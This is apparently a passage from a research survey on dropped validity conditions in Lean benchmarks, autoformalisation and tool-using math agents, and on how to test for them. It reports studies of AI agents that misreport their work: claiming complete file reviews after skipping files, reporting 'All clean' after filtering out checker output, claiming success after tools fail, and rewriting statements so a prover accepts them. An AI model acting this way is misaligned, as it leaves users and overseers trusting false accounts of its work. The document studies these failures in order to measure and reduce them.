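The third approach matches ordinary mathematics best when someone is looking for a solution, but it can give opposite answers to equivalent questions. "No x satisfies 1/x² < 0" is true if the system first adds the condition x ≠ 0. If the system first rewrites the statement as "every x satisfies 1/x² ≥ 0" and then adds the condition, the statement is false because x = 0 violates the condition. Brown proposes a translation meant to avoid both problems. It produces a division-free formula that is satisfiable only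 if the original is satisfiable without relying on a particular value for division by zero.

Because SMT-LIB lets x/0 take any value, some problems also become impossible to decide by algorithm. Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide any statement about real polynomials. *Nonlinear Arithmetic with SMTLIB Division is Undecidable* (Jovanović, 2026) shows that this is no longer true once formulas can divide by zero. Since x/0 can be any function of x, a formula can require x/0 + 1 = (x + 1)/0 for every x, and x/0 = 0 whenever 0 ≤ x < 1. The only function that satisfies both requirements rounds x down to a whole number. Adding a/0 = a then forces a to be a whole number. Formulas about real numbers can therefore express any polynomial equation over the integers, and no algorithm can decide which of those equations have solutions.

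One solution Jovanović suggests is to fix a value for division by zero. SMT-LIB already does this for machine integers, where dividing an unsigned number by zero sets every bit of the result to 1, giving 255 for eight bits. The standard's explanation, reproduced in *div by 0*, is that a fixed value simplifies solvers, although not all users prefer it. An agent therefore can't assume that a single solver uses one convention throughout.

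### The 2026 audit of Lean benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for unguarded operations in five benchmarks for theorem-proving models. They searched 13 released versions, with about 10,000 problems in total, many of them duplicates.

Their checkers are programs that read Lean statements. When the division checker finds a/b, it tries to prove b ≠ 0 with three of Lean's automatic proof methods. The first searches the stated hypotheses for the condition, the second applies simplification rules, and the third uses linear arithmetic, which can derive b ≠ 0 from 0 < b. If all three fail, the checker issues a warning. Other checkers do the same for natural-number subtraction, where the condition is that the result isn't negative, and for functions such as square roots and logarithms.

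A warning means only that the checker found no proof of the condition. The three methods prove about 60% of the conditions that hold, and they can miss one that is built into a variable's type, such as the positive real numbers. Even an unguarded division may be harmless, as in x²/x = x. The researchers therefore count certified issues separately. These are issues that a program has established, such as a counterexample, contradictory hypotheses, or an axiom that lets a prover assume something without proof.

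| Benchmark version | Problems | All findings | Division warnings | Natural-number subtraction warnings | Certified issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath, full | 5,560 | 3,250 | 1,127 | 582 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 81 | 7 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, corrected | 371 | 67 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| miniF2F, Yang's version | 488 | 135 | 34 | 24 | 6 |
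| miniF2F-v2, competition version | 488 | 193 | 45 | 28 | 8 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 | 27 | 1 |
| All 13 versions | 10,318 | 4,833 | 1,518 | 796 | 398 |

Half of the 398 certified issues are axioms in ProverBench, so the total is not a count of dropped conditions. The 1,518 division warnings are more relevant, but each one flags an operation rather than a faulty problem, and one statement can cause several warnings.

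To remove false alarms, the researchers had language models read the code around each warning and decide whether the condition was present in a form the checker had missed. On ProverBench, filtering with GPT-5.2 reduced the warnings from 427 to 277. Division warnings fell from 187 to 142, subtraction warnings from 89 to 52, and warnings about functions such as square roots from 151 to 83. The starting counts don't match the audit's main results, which list only 81 division warnings for ProverBench, so the absolute numbers are uncertain.

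Of the 55 ProverBench warnings that the researchers labelled by hand, 42 were real and 13 were false alarms. The GPT-5.2 filter wrongly dismissed seven of the real ones and kept three of the false alarms. The paper reports that filtering on ProverBench preserved every known real problem, which is hard to reconcile with those seven dismissals. The 277 remaining warnings are best treated as a list for human review.

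One certified defect is a missing condition that made the hypotheses of an early CombiBench problem contradict each other. The problem concerned an infinite word that repeats with minimal period N. The Lean version expressed "minimal" by requiring that no number smaller than N is a period. But zero is smaller than N, and it counts as a period in Lean because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. A model-generated proof used the contradiction to derive the conclusion without any of the intended mathematics. Requiring the smaller number to be positive would have prevented this.

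A missing hypothesis doesn't always make a theorem false or empty. The audit's main example is a ProofNet linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the condition essential, but the result also holds in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, which Mathlib accepts, so the Lean statement is a true generalization of the textbook's.

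Defects like these can raise or lower a model's score. The researchers corrected 20 problems with certified defects and retested two proving models that had solved none of the originals. One then solved three, and the other solved two. Statements that omit part of the task can raise scores because they are easier to prove. Neither kind of defect is an error by the model under test, and the audit doesn't measure how often a model drops a condition when it writes a statement itself.

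### Missing conditions in machine-written statements

Translating a problem from ordinary language into a formal statement is called autoformalisation. In *StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), two Lean experts reviewed 100 statements written by models and identified six common types of error. One is "missing or incorrect addition of conditions or conclusions", as when a problem asks when an inequality becomes an equality and the formal statement omits that part. Another is wrong or undeclared variable types, including lost domain restrictions.

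The study by Wu and colleagues doesn't show how common dropped conditions are. Its first error type groups missing conditions with added ones, and errors in conditions with errors in conclusions. Wu and colleagues then had GPT-4o classify errors in about 10,000 outputs, but they report the results in two broad groups. Missing conditions count as misunderstanding the problem and wrong types count as mistakes in translating it to Lean, so lost validity conditions appear in both groups.

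In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared human and automated reviews of machine-written statements. Two translation models, Herald and Kimina, had up to 128 attempts at each problem. On the test problems, an automated judge rated 97.5% of Herald's translations as correct, but human reviewers accepted only 62.7%. For Kimina, the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%.

With one attempt per problem, the automated ratings were lower than the human ones, at 49.6% against 55.3% for Herald and 58.6% against 88.1% for Kimina. Automated review can therefore err in both directions. Repeated attempts probably favour false approvals, because a faulty statement needs to pass only once. An agent that keeps rewriting a statement until an automated reviewer approves it runs the same risk.

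Ospanov and colleagues also corrected more than 300 of miniF2F's Lean statements, including 16 that were impossible to prove. Some omitted part of the problem, while others added helpful assumptions or used the wrong type, such as nonnegative real numbers instead of all real numbers. They then tested pairs of models, in which one translated each problem into Lean and the other tried to prove the result. With Kimina as translator and Goedel-V2 as prover, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the original test problems, but only 49.2% had an accepted proof that also matched the original competition problem. On a corrected version of the benchmark, the figures were 74.2% and 69.7%. The gap fell from 28 points to less than five, which suggests that defects in the benchmark caused most of it.

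In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) tested Reflexion, a method in which a model repeatedly revises its own translation using feedback. On ProofNet, Lean accepted 86.3% of the outputs, but only 72.0% were both accepted and judged faithful to the source by a language model. By that judgment, about one accepted output in six had a different meaning. Xu and colleagues warn that a revision can change a statement's meaning to satisfy the prover. A model could do this by dropping a troublesome hypothesis or adding one that makes the proof easy.

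Current models can often recognise junk values when asked about them directly. In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) showed four models short pieces of Lean code from Hanson's collection of junk theorems. In separate conversations, they asked what the code meant and whether Lean would accept it. GPT-5.5 averaged 2.00 out of 2 for explaining the meaning, but predicted that Lean would accept the code in only 58% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 1.91 on meaning and 4% on acceptance. Lean accepts all of the code. A model that expects Lean to reject such statements may treat acceptance as evidence that a statement makes ordinary sense, even when it could have explained the junk value if asked.

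## How models turn tool output into a final answer

Even when a tool returns a complete result, the user usually sees only what the model writes afterwards. The model can drop a condition when it reads the output, when it decides what the output means for the user's question, or when it puts the answer into words.

### From tool output to reply

If a tool's output is too long for the conversation, the application may cut it short or save it to a file that the model reads in pieces. The model may then never read the part that states the condition.

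A model can also obtain the right information without using it. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested agents on 158 multiple-choice questions with PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water and can produce reports of over 800,000 characters. In one setup, the report appeared in the conversation, cut to a fixed length. In the other, the agents received a table of contents and chose which lines to read. They computed the correct value about as often in both setups, but gave it as their answer less often when they chose which lines to read.

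An agent's final reply can also omit results. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare agents' replies with the record of their work on research and business projects. Replies left out an average of 0.68 key results each, but the study doesn't count validity conditions separately from other results.

They also found that 54% of 480 replies from eight models were unusable, mostly because the replies relied on names or material that the requester had never seen. An agent can therefore mention a condition without conveying it, for example by writing that a formula holds "under the assumption from run 3". Copying SymPy's `Abs(arg(a)) < pi/2` into a reply instead of writing "a > 0" would have much the same effect. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) points out that when the reader is a verifier program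 that receives only a polished answer, it has no access to the uncertainty behind that answer.

### Piecewise results cut to one branch

Suppose a tool returns both cases for the antiderivative of xⁿ: the power formula for n ≠ −1 and ln x for n = −1. If the agent reports only the power formula, it turns a comprehensive answer into a generic one that fails at n = −1.

The model can drop a result's conditions in its code or in its reply. In SymPy, `result.args[0][0]` extracts the formula from the first branch of a piecewise result, and a model might add this to its code to make the result easier to reuse. The log would then contain only that formula, without its condition. If the model drops the conditions in its reply, the log still contains both branches.

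An agent is sometimes right to leave out a branch. If the user has said that n is a positive whole number, the ln x branch can't apply, and mentioning it would only add clutter. The agent therefore has to compare each branch with the user's question before dropping it.

A similar loss occurs when agents receive partial lists. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited 15 biological databases and related tools, chosen for suspected failures. It confirmed 91 cases in which a call appeared to succeed but the information was incomplete or otherwise inadequate, without adequate notice. Most of these failures arose in the tools' programming interfaces (52) or in the code that connects them to the agent (25), before the agent read anything. In the paper's illustration, an interface returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent presents them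 as "the records". The paper also reports that the agent generally disclosed an outage or a refused login but often failed to mention possible truncation, though it gives no rate for this.

### Warnings left out of the answer

Some tools return a result with a warning. Suppose an agent asks a tool to solve xⁿ = c, and the tool prints x = c^(1/n) and warns that other solutions may exist. If the agent reports only the formula, a user who sets n = 2 and c = 9 gets 3 but not −3.

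The model's code can also remove a warning before the model reads it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran Biome, a program that checks source code, and kept only the output lines that contained "Checked". The remaining line showed the number of files and that Biome had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error.

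Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 sampled reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. They separately classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 71 of these (20.9%), the agent had promised behaviour in a situation that its code didn't handle, which is the closest category to a dropped validity condition. For example, one agent raised a default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the search page still requested only 100. The 20.9% covers only problems that users noticed, and users often don't notice a dropped condition, so it isn't a rate for reports in general.

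Agents also read warnings and dismiss them. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), an agent running Claude Fable 5.1 was converting a program from Python 2 to Python 3.14 when its own type checker, which looks for mismatched kinds of data, flagged 11 methods. The agent judged them acceptable. *AgentLens* (2026) found unverifiable or overstated validation in 13 of 32 reviews of coding agents' work, including cases where agents reported clean checks after explicit failures.

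Agents handle a problem much better when the tool reports it as an error. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values from fictional company systems and made every tool call return an unusable result. With their main prompt, the model never misrepresented the outcome when the tool returned an error status. When the status was "ok" but the tool had replaced the value with `[REDACTED]`, 45.3% of responses presented an unsupported value or gave a false reason for not answering. Only 3.5% did so when the output broke off before the value. A formula with a warning beside it resembles the redacted case, because the call has succeeded and there is something where the answer should be.

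An explicit tool failure doesn't always stop a model from claiming success, however. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a necessary tool had visibly failed. Without special instructions, 22.8% of responses claimed an unsupported success. In the first three models they tested, which included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the rate was near zero with neutral prompts but 85.0% with prompts that forced a choice, so an ordinary question about a formula probably carries less risk than the overall average suggests.

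*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) suggests two reasons for such behaviour. Training may favour answers that look complete over answers that stick to the evidence, and tool failures often appear as brief text without instructions on how to respond. Both could also explain why a model drops a warning about missing solutions, but the paper doesn't test whether either is a cause.

### Sample checks reported as general facts

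Models often use code to test a formula on examples. Suppose a model tests √(x²) = x for every whole number from 1 to 100 and then tells the user that the identity is true. All the test values satisfied the condition x ≥ 0, but the reply omits it.

In one example in *From Proof to Program*, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the product of one pair plus the product of another equals the product of the third. The model ran a script that tried every pairing for each starting number up to some bound. The script found the sets starting at 1, 2 and 6. The model wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions" and gave them as the complete answer, although the script had ruled out other solutions only up to the bound.

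The answer happens to be right, and a short argument would have justified it. The smallest possible sum of two products is n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2), and the largest possible single product is (n + 4)(n + 5). A solution therefore requires

2n² + 6n + 2 ≤ n² + 9n + 20,

which simplifies to (n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0. Since n is positive, it can't exceed 6, so a search from 1 to 6 covers every case. With this argument, the script's output completes a proof.

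Agents also read too much into the results of other checks. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash relied on a verification tool to judge whether evidence was spatially plausible, which the tool doesn't assess. Tests that agents write for their own code are weak evidence that the code is correct. In *FeatureArc* (2026), only 52.7% of the development stages that ended with the agent's own test passing also passed the researchers' hidden tests. When the self-test passed in some runs of a stage and failed in others, the hidden pass rate averaged 52.9% after a passing self-test and 47.9% after a failing one.

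*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these measurements. It gave agents running 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, sets of files to review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent skipped at least one file, even though reading one distinctive line of a file counted as looking at it. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file. An agent makes the same mistake in a calculation when it tests some values and reports a result for all of them.

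### The study of tool-induced myopia

In mathematics, the main evidence comes from *From Proof to Program*, which defines tool-induced myopia as a narrowing of a model's reasoning to what its tool can compute. The definition applies even when the tool calls are correct and the code runs without errors. Using code to evaluate a determinant or find a numerical root doesn't count as myopia if the solution also contains the necessary derivation.

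The researchers collected 3,472 competition problems and asked GPT-5 whether Python would help with each one and whether Python alone would be enough. They kept the 1,679 problems for which GPT-5 judged code helpful but not sufficient. They used 1,000 of these for evaluation and the rest to develop a training remedy. Two human annotators checked a sample of 40 problems, and both agreed with 76.2% of GPT-5's "helpful but not sufficient" labels in that sample, so the benchmark probably includes some problems that don't fit this label.

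Seven models attempted the evaluation problems with and without a code interpreter. The study uses four measures:

- **Final-answer accuracy** is the share of problems with a correct final answer.
- **Miss rate** is the number of reference-solution steps absent from the model's solution, divided by the total number of reference steps.
- **Win rate** is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 prefers one version's solution to the other's, based on errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and arithmetic.
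- **Step accuracy** comes from a smaller model, trained on about 800,000 annotated steps, that scores the correctness of each solution's steps.

The last three measures cover only solutions with a correct final answer. Each arrow in the table goes from the version without code to the version with code.

| Model | Final-answer accuracy | Miss rate | Win rate with code | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
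| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% → 28.7% | 45.7% → 49.9% | 41.4% | 93.0% → 88.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% → 27.0% | 48.1% → 49.9% | 45.6% | 88.6% → 85.9% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% → 64.4% | 45.5% → 47.6% | 50.9% | 73.6% → 67.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% → 71.9% | 38.8% → 43.8% | 44.0% | 57.5% → 50.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% → 25.1% | 54.2% → 56.6% | 47.3% | 65.0% → 68.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% → 45.7% | 40.2% → 40.9% | 45.4% | 81.5% → 78.8% |
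| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% → 40.5% | 50.9% → 52.8% | 58.6% | 77.9% → 57.8% |
| Average | 37.8% → 43.3% | 46.2% → 48.8% | 47.6% | 76.7% → 71.1% |

Average accuracy rose by 5.5 percentage points with code, while all three reasoning measures got worse. Most of the accuracy gain came from o4-mini and Claude Opus 4; the other five models gained only 1.3 points on average. The miss rate, the share of reference steps missing from a solution, rose for every model, but by only 2.6 points on average. It was already 46.2% without code. Some of the missing steps may have been unnecessary, because a valid solution can take a different route from the reference.

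GPT-5 also classified the errors in the solutions. With code, errors in logic, assumptions and strategy became more common in nearly all models, while arithmetic errors became less common. The reasoning gap between the two versions generally widened as the number of tool calls rose. Harder problems may need more calls, so this doesn't show that extra calls cause worse reasoning. The length and complexity of the code did not correlate significantly with the miss rate.

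### Assumption errors and dropped conditions

The increase in assumption errors doesn't measure dropped validity conditions. The study defines an assumption error as an unproven or incorrect assumption that undermines later steps. This includes dividing by a quantity that might be zero, but also assuming that a numerical pattern continues. But leaving "a ≠ 0" out of a final answer doesn't necessarily undermine a later step, so GPT-5 might not count it.

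The error analysis also covers only solutions with correct final answers, so it excludes any solution in which a lost condition or a false assumption led to a wrong answer. It can include solutions in which the model assumed something without proof and was right, as in the problem about six consecutive integers.

The reasoning measures also have weaknesses. GPT-5 judged every pairwise comparison, including those between its own solutions. The step-scoring model gave GPT-4.1-mini the highest scores and GPT-5 the lowest, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of scoring long, complex solutions. The miss rates and step scores may also cover different problems for the two versions if the version with code solves harder problems.

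GPT-5 preferred the solutions with code for the two models that gained the most accuracy, o4-mini (50.9%) and Claude Opus 4 (58.6%), even though both had higher miss rates and lower step scores with code. Claude Opus 4 used code on 99.8% of the problems, so heavy tool use doesn't always produce solutions that GPT-5 judges to be worse.

The researchers also checked 70 solutions by hand and found tool-induced myopia in 38 of them (54.3%). They first selected solutions with correct answers for which GPT-5 preferred the version without code and the step-scoring model flagged an error, then took the ten with the highest miss rates from each of seven models. Because these solutions were chosen for looking suspicious, the rate among all solutions is probably much lower.

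When weaker models replaced a derivation with code output, their answers often included phrases such as "one numerically finds", but stronger models such as GPT-5 did not disclose the substitution. Developers therefore can't rely on such phrases to detect it. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

### Silent tool errors

Earlier work tested whether models notice when a tool returns a wrong result without an error message. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models 300 short arithmetic problems along with answers from a broken calculator. The calculator might return 21, 205 or −25 for (2 + 3) × 5 instead of 25. The models often copied the wrong number and invented a justification, and they were usually much less accurate than without a calculator. Warning them that the tool could be wrong helped most of them. When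 the models were asked to reason step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) studied the same problem with six models in longer tasks, such as booking travel. Agents recognised a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong result, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, so some of the apparent detections may have been false alarms. Asking two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every result made no measurable difference. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction may be less effective when a model has to notice an error during a task than when it judges a single result.

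In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) changed the numbers that a code executor returned for 300 arithmetic problems. On average, 14 models gave the altered number as their answer in 35.5% of cases, from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. In a comparison of six models, they adopted 40.2% of the altered results when these came from a tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. The models' access to tools also differed between the two setups, so the source alone may not explain the gap. Models probably notice a missing condition even less often than a wrong number, because spot checks rarely expose omissions. Even when a model notices an error, it may not tell the user.

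Across the code and web-search tasks, only 4.2% of the answers that used altered content included a warning to the user. A conflict was mentioned in the reasoning of two Qwen models in 87.9% and 96.0% of the code runs where they adopted the altered number, and the correct value often appeared there too. A developer who finds a condition in a model's reasoning therefore still has to check whether it appears in the reply.

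## How to test whether conditions survive

Most benchmarks for mathematical agents compare the final formula with a reference formula. An agent that drops a condition usually still gives the right formula, so it passes. A test for dropped conditions has to score the conditions separately from the formula. It also has to compare runs with and without the tool to show whether the tool contributed to the loss.

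### Answer checkers that cancel the condition

Suppose a benchmark asks for a simpler form of (x² − 1)/(x − 1). The complete answer is x + 1 for x ≠ 1, because the original expression is 0/0 at x = 1. If an agent answers only x + 1, a typical checker subtracts this from the original expression and simplifies the difference:

(x² − 1)/(x − 1) − (x + 1) = (x − 1)(x + 1)/(x − 1) − (x + 1) = (x + 1) − (x + 1) = 0

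The checker accepts the answer because the difference is zero. But cancelling x − 1 is valid only if x ≠ 1, so the checker drops the same condition as the agent.

Testing answers at random numbers doesn't help detect dropped conditions. Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2025) use such a test in *ASyMOB*, a benchmark of 35,368 symbolic mathematics problems. They accept an answer if its difference from the reference simplifies to zero or if the two agree to within 0.002% at five random points, and they consider false acceptances highly unlikely. That is reasonable for wrong formulas, but five random points will almost never include an exception such as x = 1.

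A checker could catch the omission by finding where each denominator is zero before simplifying. The original expression is undefined at x = 1, but x + 1 is not, so the checker could then look for x ≠ 1 in the agent's answer.

The 2026 SageMath study checked answers in two stages. First, SymPy simplified the difference between the agent's answer and the reference, and the checker accepted the answer if the result was zero. Otherwise, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash voted on whether the two were equivalent. The first stage accepted 39.2% of 3,990 answers, and the second accepted 747 of the rest.

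Snopov and Magai report that the symbolic stage alone made the correct decision in 81.3% of cases, treating the final verdict as correct. This measure can't detect wrongly accepted answers, because the judges never saw answers that the symbolic stage had accepted. If the stage compares answers with a plain x + 1, an agent that submits x + 1 without the condition x ≠ 1 would pass immediately. A piecewise answer that includes the condition would probably need the judges' approval, because its difference from x + 1 wouldn't simplify to zero.

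Some of the study's questions also state the conditions, so the agent doesn't have to discover them. One problem about knots asks for a formula for p ≥ 2, and the expected answer is p − 1. Another asks for a formula for p ≥ 4, and the expected answer is (p − 2)/2 rounded down.

### Substitution and missing solutions

Another common check is to substitute the proposed solution into the original equation. The equation x² − 11x + 24 = 0 has the solutions 3 and 8. If an agent reports only 8, substitution gives 64 − 88 + 24 = 0, so the answer passes even though it omits 3.

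Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, states the gap formally. Let C be the set of proposed solutions, and let P(x) mean that x satisfies the problem. Substitution can establish that

for all c in C: P(c),

but a complete answer also requires that

for all x: P(x) ⇒ x is in C.

A missing solution violates only the second statement, and the checker never tests that solution because it isn't given it. In one of Yin's examples, a system had to find every value of a for which a function's maximum between 0 and 2 equals 3. It proposed a = 2, which passed, although a = 0 also works. The checker found the omission when it computed the full solution set {0, 2} and compared it with the answer.

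Testing more values helps only if one of them exposes the gap. In a run of 20 problems, three incorrect answers passed Yin's sampling check, all because the sample missed the relevant values. These are small tests by a single author, but the first point follows from logic and doesn't depend on them.

Comparing solution sets works only if the reference set is complete. For ax = b, Mathematica's `Solve` returns only b/a, so a checker that uses it as the reference will miss the special cases at a = 0. A complete reference would have to come from `Reduce` or be worked out by hand.

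### Condition recall and condition precision

Let R be the set of validity conditions that an answer requires, and S the set that the agent states in its final answer. Then

condition recall = |R ∩ S| / |R|

condition precision = |R ∩ S| / |S|

where R ∩ S contains the conditions in both sets and the vertical bars mean "the number of". Recall falls when the agent omits a required condition, and precision falls when it adds an unnecessary one.

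For example, a(b − 1)x = c has the solution x = c/(a(b − 1)), which requires a ≠ 0 and b ≠ 1. If the agent states a ≠ 0 and c > 0, its recall is 1/2 because it omitted b ≠ 1. Its precision is also 1/2, because c can be any number.

A grader has to compare conditions by meaning, since "for nonzero a" is the same as a ≠ 0. It also needs a rule for conditions that are too strict. If the agent states a > 0 when the required condition is a ≠ 0, it excludes zero but also every negative value, where the formula works. A reasonable rule is to give credit for recall if the stated conditions imply the required one, and credit for precision only if the required conditions imply the stated one. Under this rule, a > 0 gets credit for recall but not precision, so an agent can't score high on both by adding broad restrictions.

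The required set also depends on the question. If the user has already said that a is positive, the answer doesn't need to repeat that a ≠ 0.

Neither measure covers what happens when a condition fails. An agent that answers "x = b/a for a ≠ 0" has perfect recall, but its answer doesn't tell the user what happens at a = 0.

### Problems with known conditions

The test needs problems for which the author knows every exception. The problems should include single excluded values, excluded ranges and whole-number requirements, because agents may lose some kinds more often than others.

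Familiar problems are a poor choice. A model probably remembers from textbooks that the usual formula for ∫ xⁿ dx fails at n = −1, so it could state the condition even if the tool had dropped it. Shalyt and colleagues reduce the effect of memory by altering 100 starting problems with extra symbols, numbers or complicated expressions. One of their examples turns ∫ x²eˣ dx into

∫ x²e^(Fx) dx = e^(Fx)·(F²x² − 2Fx + 2)/F³.

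The new formula fails at F = 0, where the antiderivative is x³/3. The same technique can move a familiar exception. For example, the power rule fails when the exponent is −1, so ∫ x^(2B−3) dx = x^(2B−2)/(2B − 2) fails at B = 1.

The benchmark would need two changes to measure condition recall. The first is to remove the sample prompt's assumption that the added symbols are real and positive, which already excludes F = 0. Without that assumption, F ≠ 0 would be a required condition. The second is to allow a free-text answer, because the prompt requires the response to end with a single expression, which leaves little room for "for F ≠ 0". A separate field for conditions would also solve this, but it might remind the model to look for them, so free text is better for measuring ordinary behaviour.

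In *What Is a Theory Worth to an LLM Solver?*, Gao and Bi (2026) invent problems with unpublished theorems. In one family of problems, particles of several kinds collide in pairs, and each pair either vanishes or turns into another pair. A simple formula gives the expected total penalty from the collisions, but only if certain weights satisfy one linear equation for each pair of kinds.

The theorem doesn't apply in about 20% of the test problems for these invented families. Using it anyway gives one predictable wrong number, so a program can detect the mistake from the final answer alone. This would suit a test of dropped conditions because a grader wouldn't have to interpret the wording of a reply.

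Gao and Bi also had models work out the theorems from sample problems. In one family, two of a strong model's three attempts found the right form of the formula but not the condition that determines its values. A second model solved almost none of the problems when given the notes from these attempts, compared with 82% when given the complete theorem. This loss was obvious because the formula was unusable without the condition. A dropped a ≠ 0 is harder to notice because the formula still works almost everywhere.

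### Faults in generated problems

A program that generates test problems can also violate their implicit constraints. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *RePro* that automatic rewriting can introduce negative values into problems about people or quantities. They compared three earlier rewriting methods on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Between 93.6% and 97.9% of the rewritten problems were feasible, meaning they had a solution consistent with basic real-world constraints, but only 80.0% to 87.4% had correct reference answers.

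Their own method first asks a language model to screen out infeasible problems, then translates the rest into Lean and keeps only those whose answers have a valid proof. The initial screening matters because Lean can prove statements about a negative number of people. All the problems the method kept met the criteria, but it succeeded for only 59.2% of the MATH problems. The perfect score is partly a result of evaluating the problems with checks similar to those used to select them.

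Benchmark tasks can also omit conditions by mistake. *ScienceCUA* (2026) lists repairs to its own tasks, including a Lean problem about a function with a bounded derivative on a set S. The problem asked for a proof that the function is uniformly continuous but didn't require S to be convex, so S could have gaps. For example, a function that equals 0 between 0 and 1, equals 1 between 1 and 2, and is undefined at 1 has a derivative of zero wherever it is defined. It isn't uniformly continuous, because points on either side of 1 can be arbitrarily close while their values differ by 1.

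Shalyt and colleagues complicate some problems by inserting expressions that they describe as equal to 1 for any Q and x. One of these, ln(x)·log_x(Q)/ln(Q), is 0/0 at Q = 1. This matters little in a test of algebra, but in a test of conditions it would create an exception missing from the reference list.

An automatic reviewer can check whether a solution respects validity conditions. *Code2Math* (2026), which uses agents to create new mathematics problems, includes a checklist for verifying that all constants and variables lie in valid domains. Its example of a failed review describes a solution that assumes x > 0 although the problem allows x = 0.

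### Matched runs and altered tools

Each problem should be run in three settings:

1. The model works without a tool.
2. The tool returns the condition with its result.
3. The tool returns the same result without the condition.

For integrals, Mathematica's `GenerateConditions` and SymPy's `conds` options make it easy to test the model both with and without the condition in the tool's output. If recall is high when the tool returns the condition and low when it doesn't, the model is relying on the tool to supply it. If recall is low in both tool settings but high without a tool, the model is probably dropping conditions when it writes the answer.

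The rest of the prompt should stay the same. Shalyt and colleagues changed only a short instruction, which either encouraged Python or told the model not to use code. The SageMath study changed more than that, so its gains are harder to attribute to the tool.

A developer can also alter a tool's results before they reach the model. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) did this on 31 mathematics problems by replacing one tool result with a plausible wrong one. Some replacements removed a solution. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 received only the root 8 for x² − 11x + 24 = 0, used the fact that a quadratic typically has two solutions, and recovered the missing root, 3, by factoring.

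Without a required review, altered tool results reduced Haiku's accuracy from 100% to 72.4% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 100% to 81.5%. Both reached 100% when a prompt required them to review their work before submitting a final answer. However, the altered result appeared only once, so a model that repeated its tool call received the correct one, as happened in 11 of the 55 trials with a required review. A test of dropped conditions should therefore withhold the condition from every call.

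The researchers also excluded 27 of 248 trials because the agent never used the altered tool. A condition can't be lost in a call the agent didn't make, so the analysis should record whether the agent used the tool.

### Follow-up questions and control problems

After recording the agent's first answer, the tester can ask about the excluded value: "What is the solution when a = 0?" This shows whether the model can handle the exception once someone points it out. The question has to come after the first answer because it reveals where the exception is.

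A correct reply doesn't mean the model would have mentioned the exception unprompted. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 12 models on steel beams and spinning disks. A beam collapses above a certain load, and a disk bursts above a certain speed. Some of the requested quantities exist only below that limit, so the limit is a validity condition. The models had to label each problem "solved" or "cannot solve".

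Claude Opus 5 rejected only one of 20 impossible beam designs, although some loads were 30% above the limit. It solved all 20 possible designs and calculated the limit accurately all ten times it was asked for it separately. On 40 new impossible designs, it accepted 21 when asked for a full answer but rejected all 40 when asked only whether the load or speed was possible. A model can therefore score high on follow-up questions and still have low condition recall.

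Newer models did much better. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs they received in the main tests, including some only 0.01% over the limit, and accepted all 70 possible ones.

The study also shows why a test needs control problems, which have no exceptions and so need no caveat. GPT-6-Luna rejected 19 of 20 impossible beams, but it also flagged 18 of 38 possible beams and disks. If the test had included only impossible beams, this model would have looked almost as good as the best ones. Similarly, an agent that adds "assuming all parameters are nonzero" to every answer could look good on a test of conditions that has no control problems. Condition recall is undefined for control problems, so the tester should report how often the agent adds a condition to them anyway.

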